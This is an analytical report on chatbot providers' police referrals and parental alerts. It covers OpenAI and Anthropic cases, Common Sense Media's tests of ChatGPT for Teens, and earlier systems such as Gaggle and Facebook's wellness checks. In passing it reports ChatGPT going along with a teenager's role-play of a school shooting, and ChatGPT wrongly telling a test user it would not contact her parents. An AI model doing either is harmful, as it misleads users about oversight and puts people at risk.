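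Corley wrote in her order that the user had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor who was struggling with her mental health. OpenAI had no parental alerts in June 2025. Under its July 2026 rule, the ban could have triggered an alert, but only if OpenAI had treated her as under 18 and she had linked her account to a parent's.

Eby has said that the attack "could have been prevented". It might have been, but the police already knew something about Van Rootselaar, who had a history of mental health contacts with them, according to Associated Press. A referral would have given officers a new reason to visit her and information from OpenAI that they could have combined with their own. But the teenager might also have told them that it was all fiction, and they might have left.

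### The dispute inside OpenAI

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal described a meeting OpenAI held the previous summer to decide when to contact the police. Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases, according to Mint's summary. At the time, the company made roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, so ten cases was as many as it referred in four to eight months. A modest change in the criteria could have changed the annual total substantially.

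The staff discussed a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. OpenAI had contacted law enforcement about that student. They also debated a teenager in Texas who would spend hours after school asking ChatGPT to act out a shooting at his school. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT went along with his requests. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the employees know of no violence he has committed since.

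The Texas case is hard to judge because it has features of both fiction and planning. Unlike most fiction, the boy's chat included a map of where he spends his days and a photograph of him holding a gun. A reviewer reading the chat could not tell whether the gun was real, whether it belonged to his family or whether he had frightened anyone at school.

The investigations team wanted to notify the authorities far more often. Much of the case for doing so is that police can find out things a reviewer can't. An officer can ask the parents about the gun and the school about the boy. If the company waits until it is sure, it may be waiting for evidence that will never appear in a chat. On this view, a referral is a request that someone better placed check, so reviewers should make one even when they think the user is probably harmless.

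The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing what Altman had said inside the company. OpenAI said it worried that too many referrals would themselves cause harm, particularly by distressing young people and their families when police arrive unannounced. Every mistaken visit causes some of that harm, and a referral can prevent violence only when the danger is real. A less visible harm is that users who think a dark message may bring police to their door may stop writing such messages, depriving reviewers of the warnings they rely on.

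Which side is right depends largely on how many of the flagged users are dangerous and how much damage a mistaken visit does. Even if police had told OpenAI what they found each time, the company would have learned very little from 15 to 30 referrals a year about the many flagged users it never reported.

The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Mint describes some employees as frustrated with the company's reluctance. People who lost the argument probably had more reason to talk to a reporter than those who won, so the leaked cases may be the ones that make restraint look worst. Still, the much higher total for the third quarter of 2026 suggests that OpenAI has since moved towards the investigators' position.

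### Darren Zhou

The best-documented referral concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. News reports about him draw on the same court records and on The Palm Beach Post, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

In March 2026, Zhou started writing to ChatGPT about a woman who had ended their six-month relationship. Over the following weeks he described plans to wait for her outside her gym and kill her if she refused to take him back. He also wrote about kidnapping and sexually assaulting her, and eventually about harming members of her family. In one message he wrote that he would kill her "by the end of this month".

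OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI. Six days before his arrest, the FBI alerted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and handed over two months of his messages, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. Deputies carried out a welfare check on the woman and arrested Zhou on 29 May, so the sheriff's office must have received the case around 23 May. It is unclear when OpenAI contacted the FBI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the time since March passed at the company and how much at the bureau. If Zhou wrote the message about "this month" in March, his deadline had passed weeks before any deputy read it.

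Police also had evidence from outside the chat. The woman told deputies that she had been afraid of Zhou and that he kept contacting her from other numbers after she blocked him. She had saved screenshots of threatening messages but had not initially reported them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. The referral therefore brought police to a woman who needed help and had not asked for it, which is a benefit even if Zhou would never have carried out the murder he described.

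Zhou's lawyer said that his client had been going through a mental health crisis and owned no firearms, although Zhou had told ChatGPT that he did. The deputy who read the messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. The lawyer's account and the deputy's reading could both be true.

Zhou spent two days in jail before posting $100,000 bail, and Goldman Sachs fired him. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison, but under a plea deal the judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation. The conditions include two years of electronic monitoring, a mental health evaluation and a ban on contacting the woman. The judge said he accepted the deal only after she agreed to it.

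The deputy's file contained Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for the Brazilian man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI has complained of the same omission in his client's case. Two cases do not establish a general practice, and the FBI could have removed the replies itself. But if OpenAI normally sends only the user's messages, police cannot tell whether the chatbot suggested an idea, discouraged it or was playing a character at the user's request.

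Zhou lived in South Palm Beach, so his is presumably the cyberstalking case there that OpenAI cites as evidence that its referrals disrupt violence. It is a good example, but OpenAI chose it and has not described the outcomes of its other referrals.

### Claude users whom Anthropic reported

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes reports on the requests it receives from governments. The report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests and leaves out any referrals that Anthropic made on its own initiative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. News reports from the second half of 2026 describe three such referrals.

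In the first case, a man in San Francisco told Claude on Friday 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on a police report that The San Francisco Standard obtained. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

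The gap from Friday to Tuesday is hard to interpret. If Anthropic's staff thought that the man was about to attack, they waited a long time to call the police. Perhaps nobody read the messages until after the weekend. Or the staff may have judged the threat serious but not imminent, which would make Anthropic's threshold lower than the one OpenAI describes, an imminent risk to other people. Anthropic's privacy policy would allow that, since according to Tom's Hardware it permits disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

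Anthropic also refused to show the San Francisco police the messages, citing internal policy, according to The American Prospect. Officers had to rely on the company's description of a threat against its own chief executive. This protected the user's privacy but left the police less able to judge whether he meant the threat. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with Zhou, and the sheriff received two months of Zhou's messages.

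The second referral led to a felony charge against a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early on Saturday 26 September, she wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next night she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records date the charge to 30 September. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

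Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting that the writer sends or posts in a way that lets another person see them. The woman could argue that she thought nobody was reading. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's reviewers did read her messages, and that the company's policies warned her it might pass them on. A conviction would mainly show that she had made an unlawful threat, not that she had been about to shoot anyone. The share of referrals that end in a charge or conviction is therefore a poor measure of how often the provider was right about the danger, especially where the words alone can be a crime.

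The third case began on 24 November, when a South Korean man in his 40s told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. The police traced his internet address to an apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, and searched it for explosives on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous and did not book him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. He said Claude's answers had made him angry and he was swearing at it as a joke. Police were still considering whether he could face charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026).

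There may be a fourth. In August, police in San Antonio, Texas, arrested a 22-year-old man over questions to an Anthropic chatbot about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI had alerted them, but Tom's Hardware does not say whether the FBI found out from Anthropic or from someone else.

Two of the three confirmed cases involved threats against Anthropic's own staff or offices. Its security staff have good reason to worry. Days after the San Francisco messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed, according to Brinsa. But a company may be quicker to report a threat to its own staff than a threat to a stranger's ex-girlfriend. The American Prospect, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic follows worrying people over time through a "person-of-interest process", and that its security team was already tracking several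 of the people it reported to police. If Anthropic ever publishes a count, threats against the company would need to be listed separately. Otherwise the total could rise because the company was protecting its offices better, even if it handled threats against everyone else the same way as before.

### Referrals that may have done harm

The search in Namyangju comes closest so far to a documented over-escalation. The police searched, found nothing and said there was no danger. Anthropic's decision may still have been reasonable, since the message named a target and a weapon and the company could not inspect an apartment in South Korea. Reviewers can decide sensibly on the evidence they have and still send police to a harmless person. A provider that counts only its unreasonable decisions as errors will therefore report fewer mistakes than its users experience.

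The San Francisco case is less clear. No arrest followed, perhaps because the man was joking, the police could not prove otherwise without the messages, or a visit deterred him. The Brazilian case could prove the most serious. If a court agrees with the man's lawyer that he is innocent, OpenAI's referral will have helped to jail him wrongly for 54 days, but if the court convicts him, it may have stopped a crime.

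No case has come to light in which a chatbot provider's referral led to someone's injury or death, or in which police acknowledged visiting a novelist or an unhappy teenager by mistake. This is weak evidence that mistaken visits are rare, because the people involved have little reason to publicise them. Someone who has had to explain a violent chat to police, for example, is unlikely to want it reported in a newspaper.

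### Which cases become public

Outsiders are far more likely to hear about some outcomes than others. The table shows how each kind of case usually becomes public.

| What the provider did | The user was dangerous | The user was not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Told the police | Becomes public if prosecutors bring charges, as with Zhou. Stays hidden if a visit quietly ends the danger. | Becomes public if police or the user talk to a reporter, as in Namyangju. Usually stays hidden. |
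| Did not tell the police | Becomes public after an attack, as in Tumbler Ridge. Stays hidden if the user is stopped by someone else or changes their mind. | Almost always stays hidden. The Texas teenager, who may belong here, is known only from a leak. |

After an attack, most of the relevant records become public because police search the attacker's devices, reporters look for warnings that someone ignored, and victims' families can sue for the records. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, according to Mother Jones. His question became public because a local television station obtained his chat logs from prosecutors, and the logs would have stayed private if there had been no attack.

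This makes under-escalation look more common and more obvious than it may be. Everyone who reads Van Rootselaar's messages now knows what she did afterwards, but the reviewers in June 2025 did not, and they presumably had similar accounts to review. The Texas teenager's messages, as Mint describes them, sound at least as alarming as hers, and he is not known to have hurt anyone. Judging whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming requires knowing how many users it had flagged for comparable messages and how many of those went on to do nothing. Solomon's re-examination could have supplied at least the first number.

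Prosecutions bias the coverage in the opposite direction, by making referrals look more justified than they may be. Suppose a provider makes 200 referrals and ten lead to charges. Reporters find those ten in court files, and all ten look justified. The other 190 end in a short conversation on a doorstep. Readers would see the same ten stories whether those conversations had calmed dangerous people or frightened harmless ones.

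Among the people in these accounts, OpenAI is known to have reported only the Tennessee student, Zhou and the Brazilian man before any attack. It reported all three before July 2026, so none of the cases in the third-quarter total can be identified.

Public-records laws also affect which cases become known. The cases of Zhou, the woman in Bonita Springs and the accused Florida State University gunman all come from Florida, which has unusually broad public-records laws. A reporter there can often read an arrest report within days. The same referral in a country where police files stay closed might never reach the press, so the number of known cases in a place is a poor guide to how many referrals go there.

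Some dangerous cases remain unpublicised because specialists handle them in confidence. In spring 2026, several experts in threat assessment, the work of judging whether someone is moving towards violence, told Mother Jones that they were seeing more cases involving chatbots. One described the same troubling effects in about half a dozen recent cases. The experts' files might include cases that never reached a court because a school, a family or a doctor helped a troubled person in time. But the experts did not say how many cases had started with a referral from a chatbot provider, and they would have trouble publishing enough detail for anyone to check.

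All of this evidence concerns referrals to police. Court files and police records exposed those referrals, but they are unlikely to reveal much about parental alerts, which produce no arrest report. Families also have good reason not to tell a newspaper that their child was suicidal, or that OpenAI wrongly thought so.

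## Tests of whether parental alerts arrive

Outsiders can test the system that sends parental alerts. They open one account as a teenager, link it to another as the parent, write what a suicidal teenager might write, and wait to see whether the parent gets an alert. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute did this in the summer of 2026 and published the results in early October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report that rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

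The institute's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August and half after it. Many of the prompts were about homework, friendship or the user's age, so the total is not a good measure of how much they tested alerts. The evidence on alerts comes from two smaller pieces of work: a dedicated test on more than a dozen new accounts, and a long series of mental-health prompts on accounts that the testers used for weeks.

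News reports differ because some combined the results from new accounts with those from longer testing. The new accounts produced no alerts, and the longer testing produced four. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) combines them, saying that "only a handful" of alerts followed dangerous discussions of up to an hour. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) gives both results correctly.

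### No alerts on the new accounts

For the dedicated test, the testers created free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before sending any messages. They played four invented teenagers: Amara, 14, who is suicidal; Priya, 13, who injures herself; Vivian, 17, who restricts her food; and Elise, 16, who makes herself vomit. Each teenager had separate conversations lasting under five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes, and two of them also had one lasting an hour. That makes 18 accounts if each conversation had its own, but Common Sense Media says only "more than a dozen".

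Every conversation contained explicit statements, most of them early. Amara asked for a plan to end her life. OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, had said that "we aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt", according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. No alert arrived on any account within an hour, and the institute says none arrived at all.

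An alert might not have helped Amara. Her mother is dead, and she lives with an abusive father, who would presumably be the linked parent. One of the test messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure, but a human reviewer who read that message would have had good reason to hesitate. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives no rule for cases where the parent is the danger.

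It is unclear whether all the conversations with the two eating-disorder characters took place after OpenAI's alerts covered eating disorders. OpenAI announced these alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, and Common Sense Media does not date the conversations. One picture in its report shows a free, linked account of a 16-year-old on 17 September. That fits Elise, so at least some of the conversations probably took place after the alerts had started. In the same picture, ChatGPT tells the user that it won't contact her parents, although alerts were on for the account. A teenager who believed this would not know that a parent might hear about the conversation.

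### Four alerts on the older accounts

Before the launch, the testers ran 990 prompts over several weeks on a 13-year-old's linked account. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parent's account received two alerts, both about suicide or self-harm. They came three hours and three days after the first message that the institute classed as a crisis.

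After the launch, the testers ran 450 prompts on another 13-year-old's account, and 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of testing on that subject.

The institute's count of two alerts for 251 prompts doesn't yield a rate of missed alerts for these accounts. OpenAI does not promise an alert for every message, and many of the prompts concerned conditions such as psychosis or substance use, for which it has announced no alerts. It would be fairer to count episodes, meaning stretches of conversation after which a parent should have received an alert, but the institute does not divide its prompts that way.

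The alerts were hard to act on. According to Common Sense Media, neither of the two later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and neither was repeated, although the testers kept writing about the same dangers. A parent could not tell whether the child had been in danger that evening or the day before, and might wrongly conclude from the lack of further alerts that the danger had passed.

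### Does an account need a history?

The institute concludes from the two sets of results that alerts seem to depend on what a teenager has written over weeks rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, the system would miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then writes about suicide for the first time.

The tests don't establish this, though it would be a serious flaw if true. The older accounts differed from the new ones in at least three ways. They had a history of sensitive conversations, their owners had linked them to a parent long before, and they appear to have been paid accounts, while the new ones were free. Any of these differences could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. As the institute describes them, neither test included an account with months of ordinary homework conversations and a single crisis.

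Some of the dates also fit the explanation badly. The picture of the later suicide alert is dated 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began. Common Sense Media says the accounts behind the later alerts had been in use for weeks, but this one had at most a few days of history unless the testers had used it before that round. The fastest alert before the launch came three hours after the first crisis message, which also left little time for a record of crises to build up, though the account may have contained earlier messages about less urgent problems.

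A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could link new free accounts to a parent and leave them unused for two days before beginning the crisis conversation. If the alerts arrived, a long history would not be necessary. If they did not, the institute's explanation would look much stronger, and testers could repeat the experiment on paid accounts to see whether payment mattered.

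### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI disputes the result. In a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the institute's tests "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". If so, it added, the tests would not establish whether the alerts work as designed.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the institute's report, it objected that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before any alert can be sent. The testers rechecked their new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but they kept their conclusion.

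They had little chance of knowing about the delay beforehand. OpenAI's help page did not mention it at the start of August, before the launch, and according to the institute, the company added the information only after reviewing the draft. By 30 November, OpenAI was telling parents that it "may take up to a few hours" after linking before alerts can be sent.

The institute also replied that, before testing, it had checked with OpenAI that the teen features were fully live, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a feature can be live for the public and still inactive on an account linked an hour ago. The reply also seems hard to reconcile with the institute's own finding that eating-disorder alerts did not start until 10 September, more than two weeks after the second round of testing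 began. Perhaps OpenAI's confirmation came later than that, or covered only some features.

OpenAI's objection can't apply to the older accounts, which the testers used for weeks, so it doesn't explain why an alert took three days. It also doesn't apply to the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports OpenAI's claim that a technical issue may also have delayed messages, which could explain those cases. But such an issue could also delay alerts to real parents.

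Even if the three-hour delay explains most of the missing alerts, it matters to some families. A parent may link the accounts because something has frightened them that day. The new accounts never produced an alert, even later, so a message written during the waiting period may not trigger one after it ends. The risk is small for a family that links its accounts months before any crisis.

The institute has not published how many of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and the strength of the test's evidence depends on that number. Suppose the system sends an alert in half of such conversations. With two eligible accounts, there would be a one in four chance that no alerts were sent for either. With eight, the chance of no alerts would be one in 256. This calculation treats the accounts as independent, which is generous because the testers reused the same four characters.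 So "some" and "others" could describe either weak or strong evidence against the alert system.

### Which records would settle it

The institute has already reviewed when it linked each account. It could resolve much of this itself by publishing those times in a table, along with the times of the first and last messages, the character and the date. Readers could then exclude accounts that were too new and any eating-disorder conversations from before 10 September, and count the rest.

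Only OpenAI can explain why an eligible account produced no alert. Its logs should show when alerts became active for the account, whether an automated tool flagged a message, when a reviewer opened the case and what they decided, and whether an email or text went out. If no tool flagged Amara's request for a plan, detection failed. If a tool flagged it but no one read it for two days, OpenAI had too few reviewers or managed the review queue badly.

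A third possibility is that a reviewer read it and decided against an alert, perhaps because they worried about the father or recognised a test. A new account that starts with an explicit crisis and has no homework, jokes or gossip may not look much like a real teenager's. If the reviewer did recognise a test, the result would be weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats real teenagers.

Privacy is not much of an obstacle to publication, since the teenagers are invented and the institute could consent. OpenAI would need to know which accounts to look up. The phrase "may have" in its statement suggests that it had examined the institute's description of the method, not the account records.

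### The institute's funding and interests

Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest on the institute's website as its industry-related funders, alongside family foundations and individual donors. It says the institute has complete editorial independence. OpenAI saw the draft and the institute made some corrections, but the institute says the company had no control over the findings.

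Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a Californian law on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027. The institute's report says that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, including parental alerts. As a sponsor, Common Sense Media has some reason to show that companies need the law. But the Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI endorsed it too, and Consumer Reports says that Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on the original parental controls.

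The institute takes money from a foundation tied to the company it tested and from one of that company's main competitors. These funders have conflicting interests, and it is hard to see how the funding could have affected whether an email arrived. It could more easily have affected the choice of test, or the decision to draw a firm conclusion before sorting the accounts by how long they had been linked.

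### Earlier tests, and how fast alerts arrive

In LiFO's *ChatGPT*, a first-person account published in Greek, a father describes testing ChatGPT's parental alerts soon after OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. He received an alert about a dangerous conversation 24 hours later. He also got around the controls in five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. A linked parent would receive no alerts about the new account.

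In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested parental alerts by sending messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Its head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, told Engadget that the alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive, and that sometimes none came when the testers thought one should have.

| Test | What the testers used | Alerts received | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
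| A father, autumn 2025 | His own test of the new controls | 1 reported | 24 hours |
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | Explicit messages; number of accounts not reported | Some, but not every time | 24 to more than 48 hours |
| Common Sense Media, July–August 2026 | A 13-year-old's account, 990 prompts | 2 | 3 hours; 3 days |
| Common Sense Media, August–September 2026 | A 13-year-old's account, 450 prompts | 2 | Under an hour each |
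| Common Sense Media, August–September 2026 | More than a dozen new accounts | 0 | None arrived |

The alerts that do arrive seem to come faster than they used to. Both alerts after the launch met OpenAI's one-hour target, and none of the earlier ones did. Two alerts on one account are weak evidence, though, and a test on a quiet afternoon may be a poor guide to delivery times on a school night, when many teenagers are writing at once.

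Common Sense Media also makes a comparison with mental-health apps built for teenagers, where an equally explicit message led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those must be among the better apps, because its separate review, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, found that AI therapy apps were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, and that the safer ones involved licensed professionals. Such apps also have far fewer users to monitor than ChatGPT does. The comparison shows that a quick call is possible, but not what it would cost to offer this to every teenager on ChatGPT.

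### How well ChatGPT recognises a crisis

The institute also measured something closer to accuracy, but for ChatGPT's replies rather than the alerts. Three child psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then checked whether each reply offered a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource, any of which counted.

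ChatGPT offered a resource in reply to 77% of those 201 prompts before the launch and 74% afterwards. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88% both times. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledges that some of these changes may come from updates to the underlying model during the summer rather than from the new teen settings.

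ChatGPT also offered crisis resources when they weren't needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted one, but ChatGPT offered one in 27 of its replies. Its specificity on that subject, the share of harmless cases it correctly left alone, was therefore 10%. An unneeded hotline number does a teenager very little harm. The harm would be much greater if a system that alerts parents made the same mistake as often, but nothing in this test indicates that such a system does.

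These percentages depend on taking the psychiatrists' judgement as correct. The institute did not calculate how often its experts agreed with one another, so some of ChatGPT's apparent errors may be cases where good clinicians would disagree. Similarly, if two psychiatrists would disagree about whether to call the parents over a message, no decision by an OpenAI reviewer could satisfy both.

All four characters in the 2026 alert test also said plainly what was wrong. Teenagers who only hint at a problem would presumably be harder to detect, so even a better result would not have shown whether alerts work for many real teenagers. In November 2025, an assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise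 other mental-health conditions that affect young people.

To test age prediction, the institute's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teenage version. A child who registers as an adult may therefore not be covered by parental alerts, even if the conversation makes the child's age clear.

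### What invented teenagers cannot show

Testers who pose as teenagers can find missed alerts and measure delays because they know exactly what they wrote and when. They can also compare the alert with the conversation, which a real parent cannot do. A few dozen well-documented test accounts would be enough to find a large fault.

False alarms are harder to measure. Testers could write song lyrics about death, or ask for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and see whether the parent gets an alert. This would show which harmless messages can set off an alert, but not how often real teenagers write them, so parents couldn't use the results to judge how likely an alert is to be a mistake.

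The tests also did not cover alerts about violence, because none of the four characters threatened anyone. By the end of November, OpenAI was gradually introducing notices to parents about ended chats and temporary suspensions, and said that alerts about violence may go through a different review from those about self-harm. A tester could trigger most of these alerts only by behaving badly enough for OpenAI to close or suspend the account, and OpenAI might then refer the tester to the police.

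All of the 2026 tests used accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Torney told Engadget that teenagers in the United States talk about distress differently from teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore, so a reviewer who understands teenagers in one country may misread those in another. The results also don't apply to alerts from Meta or Character.AI, which depend on those companies' own software and staff.

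The main limitation of these tests is that the parents are invented, so the tests can't show what happens after a real parent receives an alert. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favours alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on the family. Parents learn to take an active part in restoring the child's weight, and they can't start until they know about the problem. She added that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the illness. An accurate alert could therefore still make things worse at home.

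Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, argued that OpenAI should have tested the eating-disorder alerts on a smaller group first to find out whether they were accurate and whether they led to better outcomes for teenagers. OpenAI could do something similar with its next type of alert by introducing it to some linked families a few months before others and asking both groups the same questions. It could ask whether the teenager had received help, whether the parent thought the alert was justified, and whether the teenager had unlinked the account or stopped confiding in anyone.

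## What published counts have revealed about older reporting systems

Schools, social networks and police forces were handling automated warnings years before chatbot providers began to send them. Software that scans students' accounts alerts school staff, Facebook asks local authorities to check on people who may be suicidal, and internet companies' reports of child sexual abuse material end up with police. In some places the recipients have counted how many of these warnings turned out to matter. Outsiders have learned more about accuracy from those counts than from the companies' own totals, but three systems are a small sample, and each deals with a different danger.

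### Software that scans students' accounts

Gaggle is a monitoring product that American schools buy. It can scan a student's Google or Microsoft account, including emails, documents, website links and calendar entries, according to the AI Incident Database. Gaggle says that "trained safety professionals" check the flagged material for false positives before the school hears about it.

Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. The Associated Press obtained the district's records of these judgments through a public records request, and Fortune (2025) republished the agency's story.

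That leaves a little over 400 alerts that the officials considered worthwhile. The total alone would have been consistent with anywhere from zero to 1,200 students being in trouble. The officials' verdicts also showed that roughly a quarter of the nonissues came from schoolwork, a cause the district could address. Journalism students at a Lawrence high school successfully campaigned to have their files excluded from the monitoring, according to the Knight Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy*.

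If Gaggle's description of its process is right, its reviewers had already read these alerts and passed them on. A lawsuit in Lawrence alleges that the company outsources the reviews to contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic also use human reviewers before contacting anyone. Their reviewers may be better trained or apply a stricter threshold, but the Lawrence figures show that a system with human review can still send mostly false alarms.

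Officials could not always see the material they were judging, which also weakens their verdicts. Gaggle flagged several photography students' projects for nudity, and the students said there was none. The software had removed the files from their accounts, so even the students couldn't look at them and found it hard to discuss them with administrators, according to News From The States. The San Francisco police had a similar problem when Anthropic described a threat but would not give them the messages.

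Public records from elsewhere show how harmless material can set off an alarm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records in which school software had flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet*, or material about Martin Luther King Jr. These examples don't show how often this happens, and a company could truthfully reply that they are rare. Fortune notes that the companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, so outsiders can check such a reply only where a school has kept its own figures.

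In another district, Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student there had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may be in more distress than others, or they may write more fiction. The count doesn't include what the school concluded about each student, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

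A counsellor at another Vancouver school defended the less serious alerts, saying they gave her a reason to meet students she hadn't met and build a relationship with them. On that view, a false alarm leads to a short conversation and may even do some good.

WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025) reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Students were hospitalised under the Baker Act, Florida's law on involuntary psychiatric examination. Critics say that offhand remarks often trigger these interventions, which can traumatise students.

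The Polk figure shows the consequences of the alerts better than their accuracy. Seventy-two hospitalisations could mean that the software found 72 students in serious danger, or that adults overreacted to some of the alerts. Readers would need the examination results to tell which, such as how many students the doctors sent home the same day and how many they kept for treatment. The other 400 or so alerts are just as ambiguous, because schools may have helped many of those students without sending them to hospital.

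Ranking the two districts would also be a mistake. Lawrence received about 120 alerts a month and Polk about ten, but Polk may have counted only the more serious ones or set the software differently. Recipients who count separately will usually count different things unless they share definitions.

Releasing the recipients' records can also expose private information. When the Vancouver school district answered a request about its monitoring, it accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. A count of alerts in each category would have answered most questions about accuracy without exposing any student's documents.

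### Facebook's wellness checks

Facebook's system for users at risk of suicide is the closest precedent for a chatbot referral. An algorithm or another user flags a post, a trained employee reads it, and in serious cases Facebook may contact local authorities. The company made the system available worldwide except in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details, according to Advisory Board (2019).

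In November 2017 Facebook said in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that it had worked with first responders on more than 100 "wellness checks" (welfare checks) over the previous month. That figure covered only reports from its own proactive detection. Facebook (2018) reported that the number had passed 1,000 by September 2018, again from proactive detection alone. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that over the previous year Facebook had "helped first responders quickly reach around 3,500 people globally who needed help".

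The first two numbers are consistent, because 100 checks a month for ten or eleven months comes to a little over 1,000. The third is harder to reconcile, because if it measured the same thing, Facebook's total would have risen from just over 1,000 checks to about 3,500 in two months. More probably, Zuckerberg also included cases that began with a worried friend's report, or the September figure was out of date when Facebook published it. Plotting the three numbers on one chart would therefore show a sharp rise in suicidal danger, or in Facebook's vigilance, that may never have happened.

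Zuckerberg's wording also implies that the system made no mistakes, because he described everyone the responders reached as a person "who needed help". MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Facebook would not say how many of the 3,500 checks were real emergencies, or give the accuracy rate of its software. Mason Marks, a legal scholar who studies the system, argued in the article that Facebook should be open about the evidence because its algorithms can send police to someone's door. He also wanted somebody to check for side effects, such as people becoming less willing to talk frankly about suicide on Facebook.

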